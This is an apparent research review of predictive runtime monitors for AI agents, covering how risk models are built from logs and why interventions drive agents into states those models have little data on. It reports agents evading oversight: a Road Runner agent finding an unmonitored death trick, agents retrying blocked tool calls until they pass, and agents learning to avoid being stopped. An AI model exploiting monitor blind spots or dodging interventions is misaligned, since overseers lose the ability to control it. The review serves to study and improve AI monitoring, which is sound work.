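# When interventions move monitored AI agents into states their risk models have not seen

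## What a risk monitor is and which states it has data on

A runtime monitor is a program that watches an AI agent and can stop or redirect it before an action takes effect. The agent is usually a large language model connected to tools that let it work through a task step by step, for example by opening files, running commands, sending messages or steering a robot. Simple monitors check each proposed action against a list of rules. Predictive monitors estimate how likely the agent's next steps are to end in harm, and intervene when the estimate is high. They base this estimate on data, mostly records of agents that nobody interrupted. After an intervention, the agent continues from a different state than it would otherwise have reached, and the records may contain little data on that state.

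### The monitoring loop

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an office agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file and sends a message that includes the raw customer data through an external email service. Together these steps leak confidential information, although each one looks routine.

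The agent's *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the files it has opened, the tools it has used and, for a language-model agent, its history, because the model reads that history before each action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to choose an action in each state.

A monitor checks an agent's chosen action before it is carried out. Suppose the agent proposes to send an email. The monitor works out what state the run is in, or would be in after the email, and consults a *risk model*, a learned estimate of the probability that a state or action leads to harm. If the estimate is below a threshold, the email goes out. If not, the monitor makes an *intervention*: it blocks the action, adds a warning to the agent's context, pauses for a person's approval, or suggests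 something safer. The *fallback* is what happens in place of a refused action, such as leaving the message in a drafts folder.

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's system, the risk model is a lookup table with five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent that has read sensitive data is at "mild" or above. In communication tasks, a "mild" agent has an 85% chance of committing a violation within five steps. In debugging and system administration, the chance is below 5% at every level. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor would interrupt the office agent well before it wrote the email.

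The *monitored policy* is the joint behaviour of the agent and monitor, which differs from the behaviour of the agent alone. It has its own *state distribution*, meaning how often each state occurs. Logged data have *coverage* of the monitored policy to the extent that they contain the states it reaches and the actions it takes. A state is *unfamiliar*, or out-of-distribution, if it is rare or absent in the data used to build the risk model.

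### What present risk models learn from

The most transparent way to build a risk model is to count how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this with states defined by yes-or-no questions that an expert chooses for the domain. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one symbolic state. The counts yield a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", so the chain gives that step a probability of 16.85%. The monitor's score is the probability that a run continuing from the present state never reaches an unsafe one.

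Before deployment, Wang, Wei and colleagues collected 30 traces for each household task, using an agent built on GPT-4o mini, and 30 for each scenario in a driving simulator. They did not update the chains afterwards. Without a monitor, 40.63% of the household runs were unsafe. With the threshold at a 0.9 probability of staying safe, warning the agent through its prompt lowered this to 14.07%. Halting the agent lowered it to 2.60%, but task completion fell from 59.38% to 10.42%.

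Thirty traces leave many possible transitions unseen. The household chains therefore use Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of every transition that the domain's rules allow. A transition that occurred c times in n departures gets the probability (c + 1)/(n + k), where k is the number of allowed transitions from that state. The driving chains use raw frequencies, so a transition missing from the traces is treated as impossible. They omit smoothing because a simulated car stays in the same symbolic state on more than 99.9% of steps, and a statistical guarantee with smoothing would need far too many traces. Even the weaker guarantee for driving requires 185 to 1,016 traces, and the household version requires at least 530, so neither set of chains has a statistical guarantee. The list of states also comes from the traces, and Wang, Wei and colleagues state no rule for a run that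 reaches a symbolic state outside the list.

Counting is impractical when the state is a whole computer screen, so *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model instead. The model receives the screen as text, the proposed action, the task, the safety policies and up to seven recent steps. It then describes the action's immediate effects, its later consequences for the task, and which policies either would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score passes the threshold, the agent gets the explanation and has to propose another action. The score measures the severity of the predicted violations, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm.

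SafePred relies mostly on data from its language model's general training, which does not include a count of visits to each state. Chen and colleagues also trained a small predictor, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 examples of larger models' predictions for OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with risks built in. With a large model as predictor, an agent built on GPT-4o complied with the safety policies in 99% of OS-Harm tasks, up from 87%. On WASP, which tests resistance to instructions planted in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. SafePred-8B reached 94% on OS-Harm, but its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so that result is little evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar states.

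SafePred's prompt requires the model to fill in every field of its answer, and there is no field for "cannot tell". Chen and colleagues describe no check for unfamiliar states. They do report that smaller open models without the extra training often rated reasonable exploration as high risk, which is a symptom of missing knowledge. They also acknowledge that the method depends on the accuracy and *calibration* of its predictions. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual rates.

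*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returns to learning from logs but uses no hand-made symbols. A language model with fixed weights turns each observation and action into a vector. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the trajectory and predicts how the proposed action will change it. This network is a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action.

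DreamGuard computes two scores from that prediction, one for the chance that the action itself would do harm and one for harm that is building up. The second score's training target was 1 on the step just before the first hazardous action, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that, so the score is closer to a measure of how near the hazard is than to a probability. DreamGuard averages this second score over recent steps and combines it with the first so that the result is high if any input is high. If the immediate-hazard score is above its threshold, the output is BLOCK. Otherwise, a combined score above its own threshold gives HOLD, a more cautious interruption, and everything else gets PASS.

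All of DreamGuard's training and calibration data come from SafetyDrift, which consists of 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks by an agent built on Claude Sonnet. Lin and colleagues found the highest score in each safe run held out of training, then set each threshold so that only a chosen fraction of these maxima exceeded it. New safe runs of the same kind should then raise false alarms at about that rate, but this reasoning does not hold for other kinds of runs. With the same thresholds, false alarms occurred in 3.7% of safe runs on SafetyDrift's test set and 29.4% on AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks with planted instructions. The 3.7% figure is rough because it seems to come from one alarm in 27 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Because the comparison is between two benchmarks, it doesn't show how much a monitor's own interventions disrupt its calibration.

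DreamGuard still did well in a live test on 100 cases from another benchmark, with an agent built on GPT-5.1. Its safety rate on the unsafe cases was 72.92%, compared with 18.75% with no defence, and the agent kept a 90.38% utility rate on the harmless ones.

The decision rule uses only the two risk scores and their thresholds. It does not measure confidence, although Lin and colleagues describe HOLD as covering "low-confidence" evidence as well as accumulated risk. HOLD therefore does not reliably catch unfamiliar states. A state unlike anything in SafetyDrift gets a HOLD if its fused score happens to be high, and a PASS if both scores happen to be low.

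### Why there is a number for every input

A risk model is a function, so it returns a value for any input in the right format. DreamGuard's final step maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, whether or not the vector that produced it resembles a training example. A language model can likewise fill in SafePred's form for a screen unlike any in its training data.

Smoothed counts have the same property. Suppose a symbolic state appears in the traces only as the last state of a run. The chain then has no recorded departures from it, so smoothing gives every allowed next state an equal probability. If there are twelve of these and one is unsafe, the estimated risk on the next step is one in twelve, about 8%, whatever the true risk is. If the other eleven carry no danger, the estimated probability of staying safe is just under 92%, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 lets the agent proceed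 because of the number of allowed transitions rather than any evidence about that state.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that classifiers made of piecewise linear functions, a common type of neural network, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. Far enough out in any direction, such a network is a single linear function, so the gap between its top score and the others generally keeps growing. DreamGuard's layers are of a different type, so the theorem does not transfer directly, but it does rule out treating a confident score as a sign that the input resembles the training data.

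Symbolic states can also hide the fact that a situation is unfamiliar. "Stove on, robot in kitchen" is the same symbolic state whether or not a towel is lying on the burner. Even if no recorded run contained a towel, the chain still returns an estimate, and its counts make that estimate look well supported. SafetyDrift's table has a similar limitation, because it records that the agent used the email tool but not what the email contained.

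### Low risk and little evidence

The 16.85% in the stove example came from 184 departures. The monitor would have treated it the same way if it had come from six, because the monitor doesn't keep the count after dividing. Losing the count matters most for states that look safe. The table below shows how the estimates for a state that has never been followed by harm change with the number of recorded visits. The smoothed estimate assumes two possible outcomes, harm and no harm, and the last column gives the highest true rate of harm compatible with the record at 95% confidence.

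| Recorded visits, all harmless | Raw estimate of harm | Smoothed estimate | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 63% |
| 30 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

A monitor that uses raw estimates makes the same decision whether an estimate of zero comes from three visits to a state or 3,000, though only the larger sample is good evidence that the risk is low. Dhodapkar and Pishori publish intervals with their table, such as 11% to 16% for the 13% chance of going from "mild" to "violated" in one step, but their monitor uses only the single values. Among 2,375 transitions in their training data, no agent went straight from "safe" to "violated", though one could do so by emailing a confidential file that it had never opened.

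The uncertainty that more visits would reduce is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data one collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) gives the coin flip as the prototypical example of aleatoric uncertainty, and in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) review attempts to formalize the distinction. Both kinds apply to the office agent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so from the same state the agent may attach the raw file in one run and the summary in the next. Ten thousand logged runs would show how often it does each, but the next run would be as unpredictable as before. If no log contains a refusal, there is also epistemic uncertainty about what the agent does after someone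 refuses its first email, which more logs would reduce.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs ambiguous requests with asking for clarification, and missing knowledge with looking things up or deferring to someone else. It also explains why a single model has trouble separating these two sources of uncertainty. A standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge, is how much several models that all fit the data disagree. A deployed language model is a single set of weights, so the measured disagreement is zero and missing knowledge is mistaken for noise. Some researchers doubt that the two-way split suits language-model agents at all. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that much of these agents' uncertainty comes from tasks that users underspecify. That may well be right,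 but a monitor's builder can use a narrower measure, the number of times a state occurs in the logs, which anyone with the logs can check.

A model's average accuracy will not reveal its errors in unfamiliar states, because those states are by definition rare in the recorded runs and barely affect the average. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven prediction models on recorded runs. They found that overall accuracy can stay fairly high while a model misses many of the risky cases, because most recorded steps are harmless. Agents may also trust a low risk score without checking it. In one trace that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent received a zero-risk prediction and went ahead without further verification.

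A predictive monitor estimates risk best in states that are common in its logs, but its interventions may or may not keep the agent in those states. If the monitor blocks an email, the office agent might go back to editing its summary, which is a common state in the logs. Or the agent might try to deliver the same file through a tool that hardly any logged run had used at that stage. The risk model would still return a percentage, but it would have little data to base it on.

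## How an intervention changes the states an agent reaches

When a monitor blocks an office agent from sending a file, the agent may go back to its summary or look for another way to send the file. What it does next depends partly on the monitor and partly on the agent. A short formula separates the two contributions and shows why a single blocked action can affect every later step of a run.

### The monitored policy

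Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and μ(a | s) the probability that the fallback does. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, describe the joint behaviour of agent and monitor as

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · [monitor permits a in s] + μ(a | s) · w(s).

The bracket equals 1 if the monitor permits the action and 0 if not, and w(s) is the total probability of the actions the monitor refuses in state s. (The paper prints w(s) as one minus that total. This must be a slip, because the probabilities would then add up to one only if the refused actions had a total probability of exactly one half.) Permitted actions keep their probabilities, and the fallback gets the rest. Suppose the office agent would send the summary with probability 60%, attach the raw customer file with probability 30% and go on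 editing with probability 10%. If the monitor refuses the raw file and leaves the message in the drafts folder, the monitored policy sends the summary 60% of the time, edits 10% and leaves a draft 30%.

μ can describe very different designs. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, projecting it onto the closest safe action, and masking, where the agent can choose only among safe actions. Masking still needs a rule for reassigning the probability the agent gave to refused actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) scales up the probabilities of the permitted actions in proportion. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the refused probability equally among the permitted actions. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic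 Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the choice depends on how the agent is implemented, and the agent in that paper takes the permitted action with the highest learned value. With a language-model agent, often nobody sets this rule. The monitor returns a refusal, and μ is then determined by whatever the agent does next.

The effect doesn't stay at the step where the monitor acted. Write dₜ(s) for the share of runs that are in state s at step t, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then

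dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ dₜ(s) · π′(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The monitor leaves P alone, since an email has the same consequences as before. But it changes π′, which changes the distribution at the next step, and the step after that starts from the changed distribution. Even if a monitor acts only at step 3, every distribution from step 4 onwards can differ from the logs.

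A monitored run and an unmonitored run with the same random draws are identical until the first intervention. The probability of being in any given set of states at step t therefore differs between monitored and unmonitored runs by at most the share of monitored runs interrupted by then. That share can grow quickly. A monitor that intervenes independently on 2% of steps will have interrupted about 64% of runs by step 50. Only some of those runs will return to familiar states.

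### A common action gives way to a rare one

In an invented example, the office agent has 10,000 logged runs. In 6,000 it emails a summary (route A), and 60 of these runs fail by leaking something confidential. In 3,997 it attaches the customer file (route B), and about 1,199 fail. In the other 3 it puts the file in a shared folder and emails a link (route C), and none fail. The estimated risks are therefore 1% for A, 30% for B and 0% for C, and the monitor blocks B. The expected number of failures now depends on which route the agent takes in the runs that would have used B.

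| What the refused runs do | Runs on A | Runs on B | Runs on C | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 6,000 | 3,997 | 3 | 1,259 |
| Split in proportion to A and C | 9,995 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Split equally | 7,998 | 0 | 2,002 | 80 |
| Three quarters choose C | 6,999 | 0 | 3,001 | 70 |
| All choose C | 6,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 60 |

The predicted number of failures falls as more runs move to C, the route with the least data. When three quarters of the refused runs go to C, the forecast is 70 failures, which counts 1% of the runs on A and none of the 3,001 runs on C. The estimate of zero for C is based on only three runs. If more than about 40% of runs on C actually fail, blocking B has caused more failures than it prevented, and three harmless runs are too few to rule that out. Under the proportional split, the uncertainty about C hardly matters because only five runs go there.

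The proportional split describes a monitor that silently resamples from the agent's policy until it gets an action other than B. It poorly describes an agent that is still trying to deliver a file, because that agent's nearest substitute for an attachment is a shared link, even if links rarely appear in the logs.

Robot safety filters are often designed to replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The filter in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the collision-free motion with the smallest squared distance from the proposed one, regardless of whether any demonstration contains that motion. After training on demonstrations with nothing in the way, a robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer with an obstacle on the direct path. The filter eliminated collisions, which had occurred in every run without it, but it also tended to lower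 task success. Ignoring collisions, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. A second policy, GR00T N1.5, fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task. Each figure is based on 20 runs, so that rise is a difference of one run.

Missing coverage is a good explanation for the falls in success, because Huang and colleagues reversed them by training the policy on an equal number of demonstrations that took more varied paths. Success with the filter on then rose to between 65% and 90%. The experiment measured how well the policy acts after a correction. It did not test a risk model, but one trained on the original demonstrations would not have seen the states missing from them either.

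Language-model agents respond to refusals so differently that the same monitor decision can lead to different states, and no single rule for redistributing the probability will fit them all. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool refused when it had no answer to a question. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 84% of such questions, up from 24%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. Other agents keep retrying blocked actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests guardrails that deny tool calls, reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls in pursuit of 141 distinct actions. Across five models, agents met the missing requirement and got the call through for 5.5% of denied actions, or 9.1% when the denial came with an explanation.

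### A familiar situation with an unfamiliar history

An agent that goes back to editing after a refusal is doing something ordinary, but its history now includes the refusal. That history is part of the agent's state, so the agent is in a state that does not appear in logs of uninterrupted runs.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested two interventions, each triggered when a small language model predicted that the run would fail. One undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. The other let the action stand and added a warning. They ran tests on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Every case there in which an intervention turned a success into a failure began in the first two steps, when the unmonitored agent would have succeeded immediately. A single undo at the start often led the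 agent to drop a correct answer and begin an unnecessary search. The search set off further interventions until the run reached its limit of three.

This is good evidence that one intervention can change the path an agent takes, but weaker evidence about the predictor. The repeated alarms might be errors on a kind of history absent from the predictor's training data, or they might be correct because the agent really was failing by then. Vasudev and colleagues do not separate the two explanations.

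An undo that restored both the agent's context and the environment, and added no message, would return the agent to a logged state. Vasudev and colleagues tested leaving out the message after an undo. Success on HotPotQA went from 54.7% to 53.7% for one model and from 70.0% to 68.0% for another, so the wording of the message probably caused little of the damage for those two models.

Symbolic states can leave out a change in the agent's history, just as they can leave out a towel on the burner. The household robot's chain gives the same 16.85% probability that the stove comes on next whether or not the monitor has just warned the agent. The chain may well overestimate the risk after a warning, since a warned agent is presumably less likely to turn on the stove. It would underestimate the risk for an agent that responds to a warning by hurrying to finish.

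### Runs that used to end early

An effective monitor prevents some runs from failing, and some of those runs go on to reach stages that few logged runs reached. Suppose a task has many stages, a failure ends the run, and half of the unmonitored runs that enter a stage fail there. Of 1,000 logged runs without the monitor, about 31 enter stage six and one enters stage eleven. If the monitor cuts the failure rate to 10% per stage, about 590 of every 1,000 runs enter stage six and 349 enter stage eleven. Preventing more failures in the early stages therefore sends more runs into the late stages, where the monitor's estimates are based on the least data.

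The late-stage logs may also be unrepresentative of monitored runs. The 31 runs that reached stage six did so without help, perhaps because they had easier tasks. The monitored runs at that stage include many that would have failed earlier without the monitor. If the risk model's description of a state leaves out task difficulty, the model cannot distinguish the two groups.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person spend about four and a half hours on each of three Atari games, stopping a learning agent from making catastrophic moves. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They chose catastrophes that occur from the start of the game, such as dying on the first level of *Road Runner*. They write that the labour would have grown by orders of magnitude if the person had needed to keep watching until the agent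 reached the second level.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) reports that a learned policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart was perfectly safe at the original time limit, but had essentially zero probability of staying safe with a longer one. The results at the original limit did not reveal this problem. The parallel with monitoring is loose, because the experimenters lengthened the runs themselves and the failure was in a policy rather than a risk model.

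### Agents that learn around the monitor

The agents discussed so far have fixed policies. An agent that is still learning can discover which actions get past the monitor, and it will take those actions more often if they are rewarded.

In *Road Runner*, dying at the right moment on the first level lets the player repeat part of it, which earns more points than struggling with the second level. Learning agents tend to find this trick, and the Blocker was supposed to prevent it. In an early version of the experiment, deaths were rare until the agent found a new variant of the trick after 16 million frames. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The death rate then climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because that position looks unlike the rest of the game.

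Unfamiliar states were probably not the only cause of the deaths. When the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames in the training data and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. In *Pong*, where the catastrophe was simply moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, the Blocker stopped every attempt, even by an agent that had earlier been rewarded for going there. So a learning agent is mainly a danger when the risk model has gaps that the agent can find.

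*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a general theory of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from acting on a model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues judge the model by its average loss on D(θ), called its *performative risk*, rather than by its loss on data from before anyone used it. For a monitor, θ would stand for the risk model and its threshold. The theory includes, as a special case, people who change their behaviour to get a better decision.

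The theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. This holds for a fixed agent under a fixed monitor, at least while the agent's tasks stay the same. It did not hold for the *Road Runner* agent, because the states the agent visited kept changing even though the Blocker did not change. For such an agent, retraining the risk model on the altered data may help only until the agent changes again.

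### Underestimated risks get through

An action's estimated risk can be low because the action is safe or because the estimate is wrong, and a threshold on estimated risk allows both kinds of action. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 20%, and the model estimates 35% for half of them and 5% for the other half, so its errors average zero. A threshold of 10% allows only the actions estimated at 5%, each of which is four times as risky as the model predicts.

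Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward while keeping some cost below a limit, have found the same bias in estimates of cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that the lowest of several noisy estimates will be too low on average, even if each estimate is right on average. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these errors can also spread and build up, because the methods learn the cost of one step partly from the estimated cost of the next. In its experiments, a standard algorithm severely underestimated cost and did a poor job of staying within the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) calls underestimation a key factor behind such violations. If a monitor's risk model is fixed, its errors don't build up further through training, but the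 monitor still selects for low estimates every time it applies its threshold.

This selection favours unfamiliar actions because errors are largest where data are scarcest. Suppose a monitor estimates risk from raw frequencies and blocks any action whose estimate is 10% or more. If an action actually goes wrong 20% of the time and appears in the logs 30 times, there is a 4% chance that its estimate falls below the threshold. If it appears only three times, the chance is 51%, so the dangerous actions that the monitor allows are disproportionately those that are rare in the logs.

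Letting the agent retry until an action passes strengthens the selection, since each new proposal is another chance for the risk model to underestimate the danger. The *Road Runner* Blocker worked this way, and it never blocked the action with the lowest score, so that the agent always had a move. In a state where every move was fatal, the agent could still make the one the Blocker rated least dangerous.

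Calibrating the risk model on the logs gives some protection, but only for the mix of actions in those logs. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes produces a different mix.

### Interventions that make states more familiar

Stopping a run is the simplest way to avoid unfamiliar states, because the run then reaches no more states. When Wagener and colleagues prepare their agent's training data, they treat each intervention as a move to an *absorbing state*, one that the run never leaves. Handing over to a person has a similar effect while the person is in charge, although the agent may later resume from a situation it would never have produced itself. A stop can also affect later runs. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database leaves two incomplete copies, and the next run has to start from there.

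A monitor can also send the agent back to a procedure that the logs cover well. Safe policy improvement, a family of methods for improving on an existing policy using only its logs, is similar. In the version that Galesloot and colleagues build on, the new policy may give an action more probability than the old one did only if the logs contain that action in that state more than a set number of times. For rarer actions, it keeps the old probabilities. Their experiments use low thresholds of 3 or 7. The idea also applies to monitors, but the old policy's behavior is familiar only in states it used to reach.

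*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) compares two safety filters on a robot arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. One filter chose the nearest safe motion, which often pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations did not contain, and the robot completed the task in 43% of runs. The other slowed or stopped the arm along the path it was already following. This kept the arm in familiar positions, and it completed the task in 80% of runs.

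In that experiment, stopping left the arm in a familiar state because Römer and colleagues had prepared for it by leaving velocity out of the policy's inputs. An arm standing still halfway through a movement therefore looked much like one passing through the same point. The method also suits obstacles that go away because, as Huang and colleagues observe, braking along the original path cannot get a robot around one that stays in place.

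Blocking can even narrow an agent's behaviour too much for the people studying it. In *Space Invaders*, where shooting one's own barriers counted as the catastrophe, the agent was blocked at the left barrier and responded by staying to the left of it. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, which left the Blocker with no examples of shots at them to learn from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting such examples would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen.

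### What decides the direction

Whether an intervention moves a run into more or less familiar states depends on how well the logs cover the states that follow the fallback, compared with those that would have followed the refused action. A monitor that learned from logs often starts at a disadvantage because it has the best grounds for blocking behaviour that many logged runs tried and that often ended badly, like route B. The logs tend to cover such behaviour well, so the run moves into less familiar states unless the fallback is at least as common. If the refused action is itself unusual, such as waiting for the Coyote in the top corner, almost any routine fallback leads to more familiar states.

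The size of the effect is roughly the product of three numbers: the interventions per run, the share of them that lead away from the logged states, and the number of steps the agent then spends outside those states. A monitor that always ends the run makes the last number zero. A monitor that silently redraws the action from the agent's own policy keeps the share small as long as the permitted actions include common ones. If the agent is learning, the share can change from week to week even if the monitor doesn't. If the agent can read about the intervention in its context, it returns only partly to familiar states when it reaches a common situation, because its context still differs from the logged ones.

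The share is the hardest of the three to know in advance, because logs of uninterrupted runs do not show what the agent does after a refusal.

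## What happened when monitors acted on their predictions

Experiments in which monitors intervene can show four things that logs of uninterrupted runs leave out: that the monitored agent reaches different states, that the risk model has little data on those states, that its estimates there are wrong, and that interventions spoil runs that were going well. These are easy to confuse because any of them could explain a bad overall result. Researchers have measured changed behaviour and spoiled runs fairly well, but none of the experiments below measured both how unfamiliar the new states were and how accurate the risk estimates were in them.

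### Sixteen million frames of Road Runner

The *Road Runner* agent that learned to die in the top corner of the screen is the oldest of these cases, and probably still the one that best matches the worry about unfamiliar states. Without oversight, agents died on the first level 0.005 times per frame, or once every 200 frames. With the first version of the Blocker, they died 0.002 times per frame on average. That average includes both the first 16 million frames, when deaths were rare apart from a few spikes, and the surge that followed.

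Saunders and colleagues took sensible precautions. The person stopped watching only when the Blocker did well on labelled frames held out of its training, and the researchers set its threshold to miss no catastrophes if possible. But the held-out frames came from the agent's first hours of play, so the researchers couldn't use them to test the Blocker on a trick that the agent discovered much later.

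The researchers based their explanation, that the corner looked unfamiliar, on watching videos, and did not measure how far those frames lay from the training data. Correcting labels among the 20,000 frames they already had reduced the death rate to one in 10,000 frames. If the only problem had been a lack of frames from the corner, it is not obvious why better labels on the old frames helped so much. Perhaps some of the wrong labels were on similar positions, or the cleaner data helped the Blocker recognise imminent deaths more generally. The lower death rate alone also doesn't show whether the new Blocker recognised the corner or the agent never found that trick again.

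A classifier can stay accurate when the agent's behaviour changes, as the same researchers' *Pong* experiment shows. Attempted catastrophes fell from about one in 166 observations while a person was watching to around one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. The Blocker kept its perfect record even though this mix of actions was very different from the one it had learned from. But a forbidden strip of the screen is much simpler to learn than all the ways of dying in *Road Runner*.

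### Agents that learned to stay out of the monitor's way

Two experiments from 2026 show more clearly how a monitor changes which states an agent reaches. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the monitor is a shield, which limits a learning agent to actions with a low estimated risk. It permits an action if the estimated chance of staying safe over the next 100 steps is at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits those within one percentage point of the safest. The estimates come from the agent's own runs, and the researchers recomputed them every 1,000 episodes. In the standard version, each transition has a range of plausible probabilities, which is wider where data are scarce, and the shield uses the worst case in that range.

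One test environment is a 400-state grid where an ant has to get round a predator to reach a goal. The ant is more likely to slip towards the predator the closer it gets. The researchers mapped how often the ant visited each state during 10,000 episodes. Without a shield, it wandered widely around its route, and it did much the same with a shield computed from the true probabilities. With shields that used learned ranges for those probabilities, it reached the goal along a few narrow paths. With a shield that used single smoothed estimates instead of ranges, it hardly left its starting area.

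The learned shields changed the agent's states a great deal, but mostly by keeping it where it already had data. The office agent, by contrast, moves to a rarely used shared link because the link's estimated risk is zero. The difference comes from how each monitor treats missing data. A shield that assumes the worst counts rarely tried actions as dangerous and can't distinguish them from actions known to be dangerous.

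That caution can also keep an agent from finding safer behavior. In another environment, an aircraft had to keep its distance from a plane whose altitude changed at random. The agent found an imperfect route early on and flew it so often that it came to look relatively safe. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed among the options it had hardly tried. The final policies still had roughly an 8% chance of an unsafe episode.

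The visit maps are good evidence that the shield changed which states the agent visited, though they come from a single run in a single environment. They don't show how accurate the risk estimates were in the states the agent visited more often because of the shield. The researchers compared the learned transition probabilities with the true ones, but they averaged the error over all states and actions. That average would barely change if the estimates got better or worse along one narrow path.

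In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. An automatic supervisor ended the run whenever the craft descended too quickly near the ground. One training method, RLIF, rewarded the agent only for avoiding these interventions. The other, RIFT, also penalised it for departing from an earlier policy that had some ability to land. Both agents learned to avoid interventions, but only the RIFT agent landed; the RLIF agent stayed away from the ground.

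The paper's title refers to a geometric explanation of this result. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes there. The agent's intervention rate is then

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. An agent trained only to make I(d) small has no reason to prefer one way of doing so over another. If the supervisor stops every departure from an expert's choices, just one pattern of behaviour brings the rate to zero. If it stops only one bad action in one state, a huge range of behaviour does, and hovering out of harm's way is part of that range. Mathematically, the patterns that minimise the rate form a face of a many-sided shape made up of all the patterns the agent could produce, and a vaguer supervisor leaves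 a larger face.

When a supervisor intervenes late, the agent can't easily tell what it was stopped for. With a supervisor that compared each action with the best available one, the RLIF agent succeeded 62% of the time when interventions came immediately and 1% when they came 32 steps late. The RIFT agent succeeded 99% of the time in both cases.

Some of the resulting behaviour was new. When Pronovost and colleagues extended the forbidden zone to cover descent speeds that the expert itself used, the RIFT landers came down more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy ever had. Some circled back for a second attempt after a failed landing. A risk model trained on the expert's flights would have had little or no data on these manoeuvres, but the experiment did not include one. The supervisor followed rules written by the researchers or compared actions using an expert's values, so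 the study could not show what happens to learned risk estimates. It does show that a monitor's rules can fail to cover the harm that matters. When the supervisor watched only the craft's sideways motion, the RIFT landers that failed did so by crashing into the ground.

Stopping a run is the simplest way to keep that run among familiar states, but if the agent is still learning, the stop can affect its behaviour in every later run. In the same experiments, when Pronovost and colleagues let the learning algorithm treat a stop as the end of all future reward, the agent changed its behaviour to avoid being stopped, even with the penalty for interventions set to zero, and its success rate collapsed.

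### Runs that were going well

Language-model agents with fixed weights do not learn to evade a monitor, but an intervention can still disrupt them. Vasudev and colleagues measured how often this happens with the undo and the warning described earlier. Their risk model, which they call a critic, is a small language model trained on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing and other tools. They labeled each step with the final outcome of its run. They split the data by task, so none of the test questions appeared in the critic's training data.

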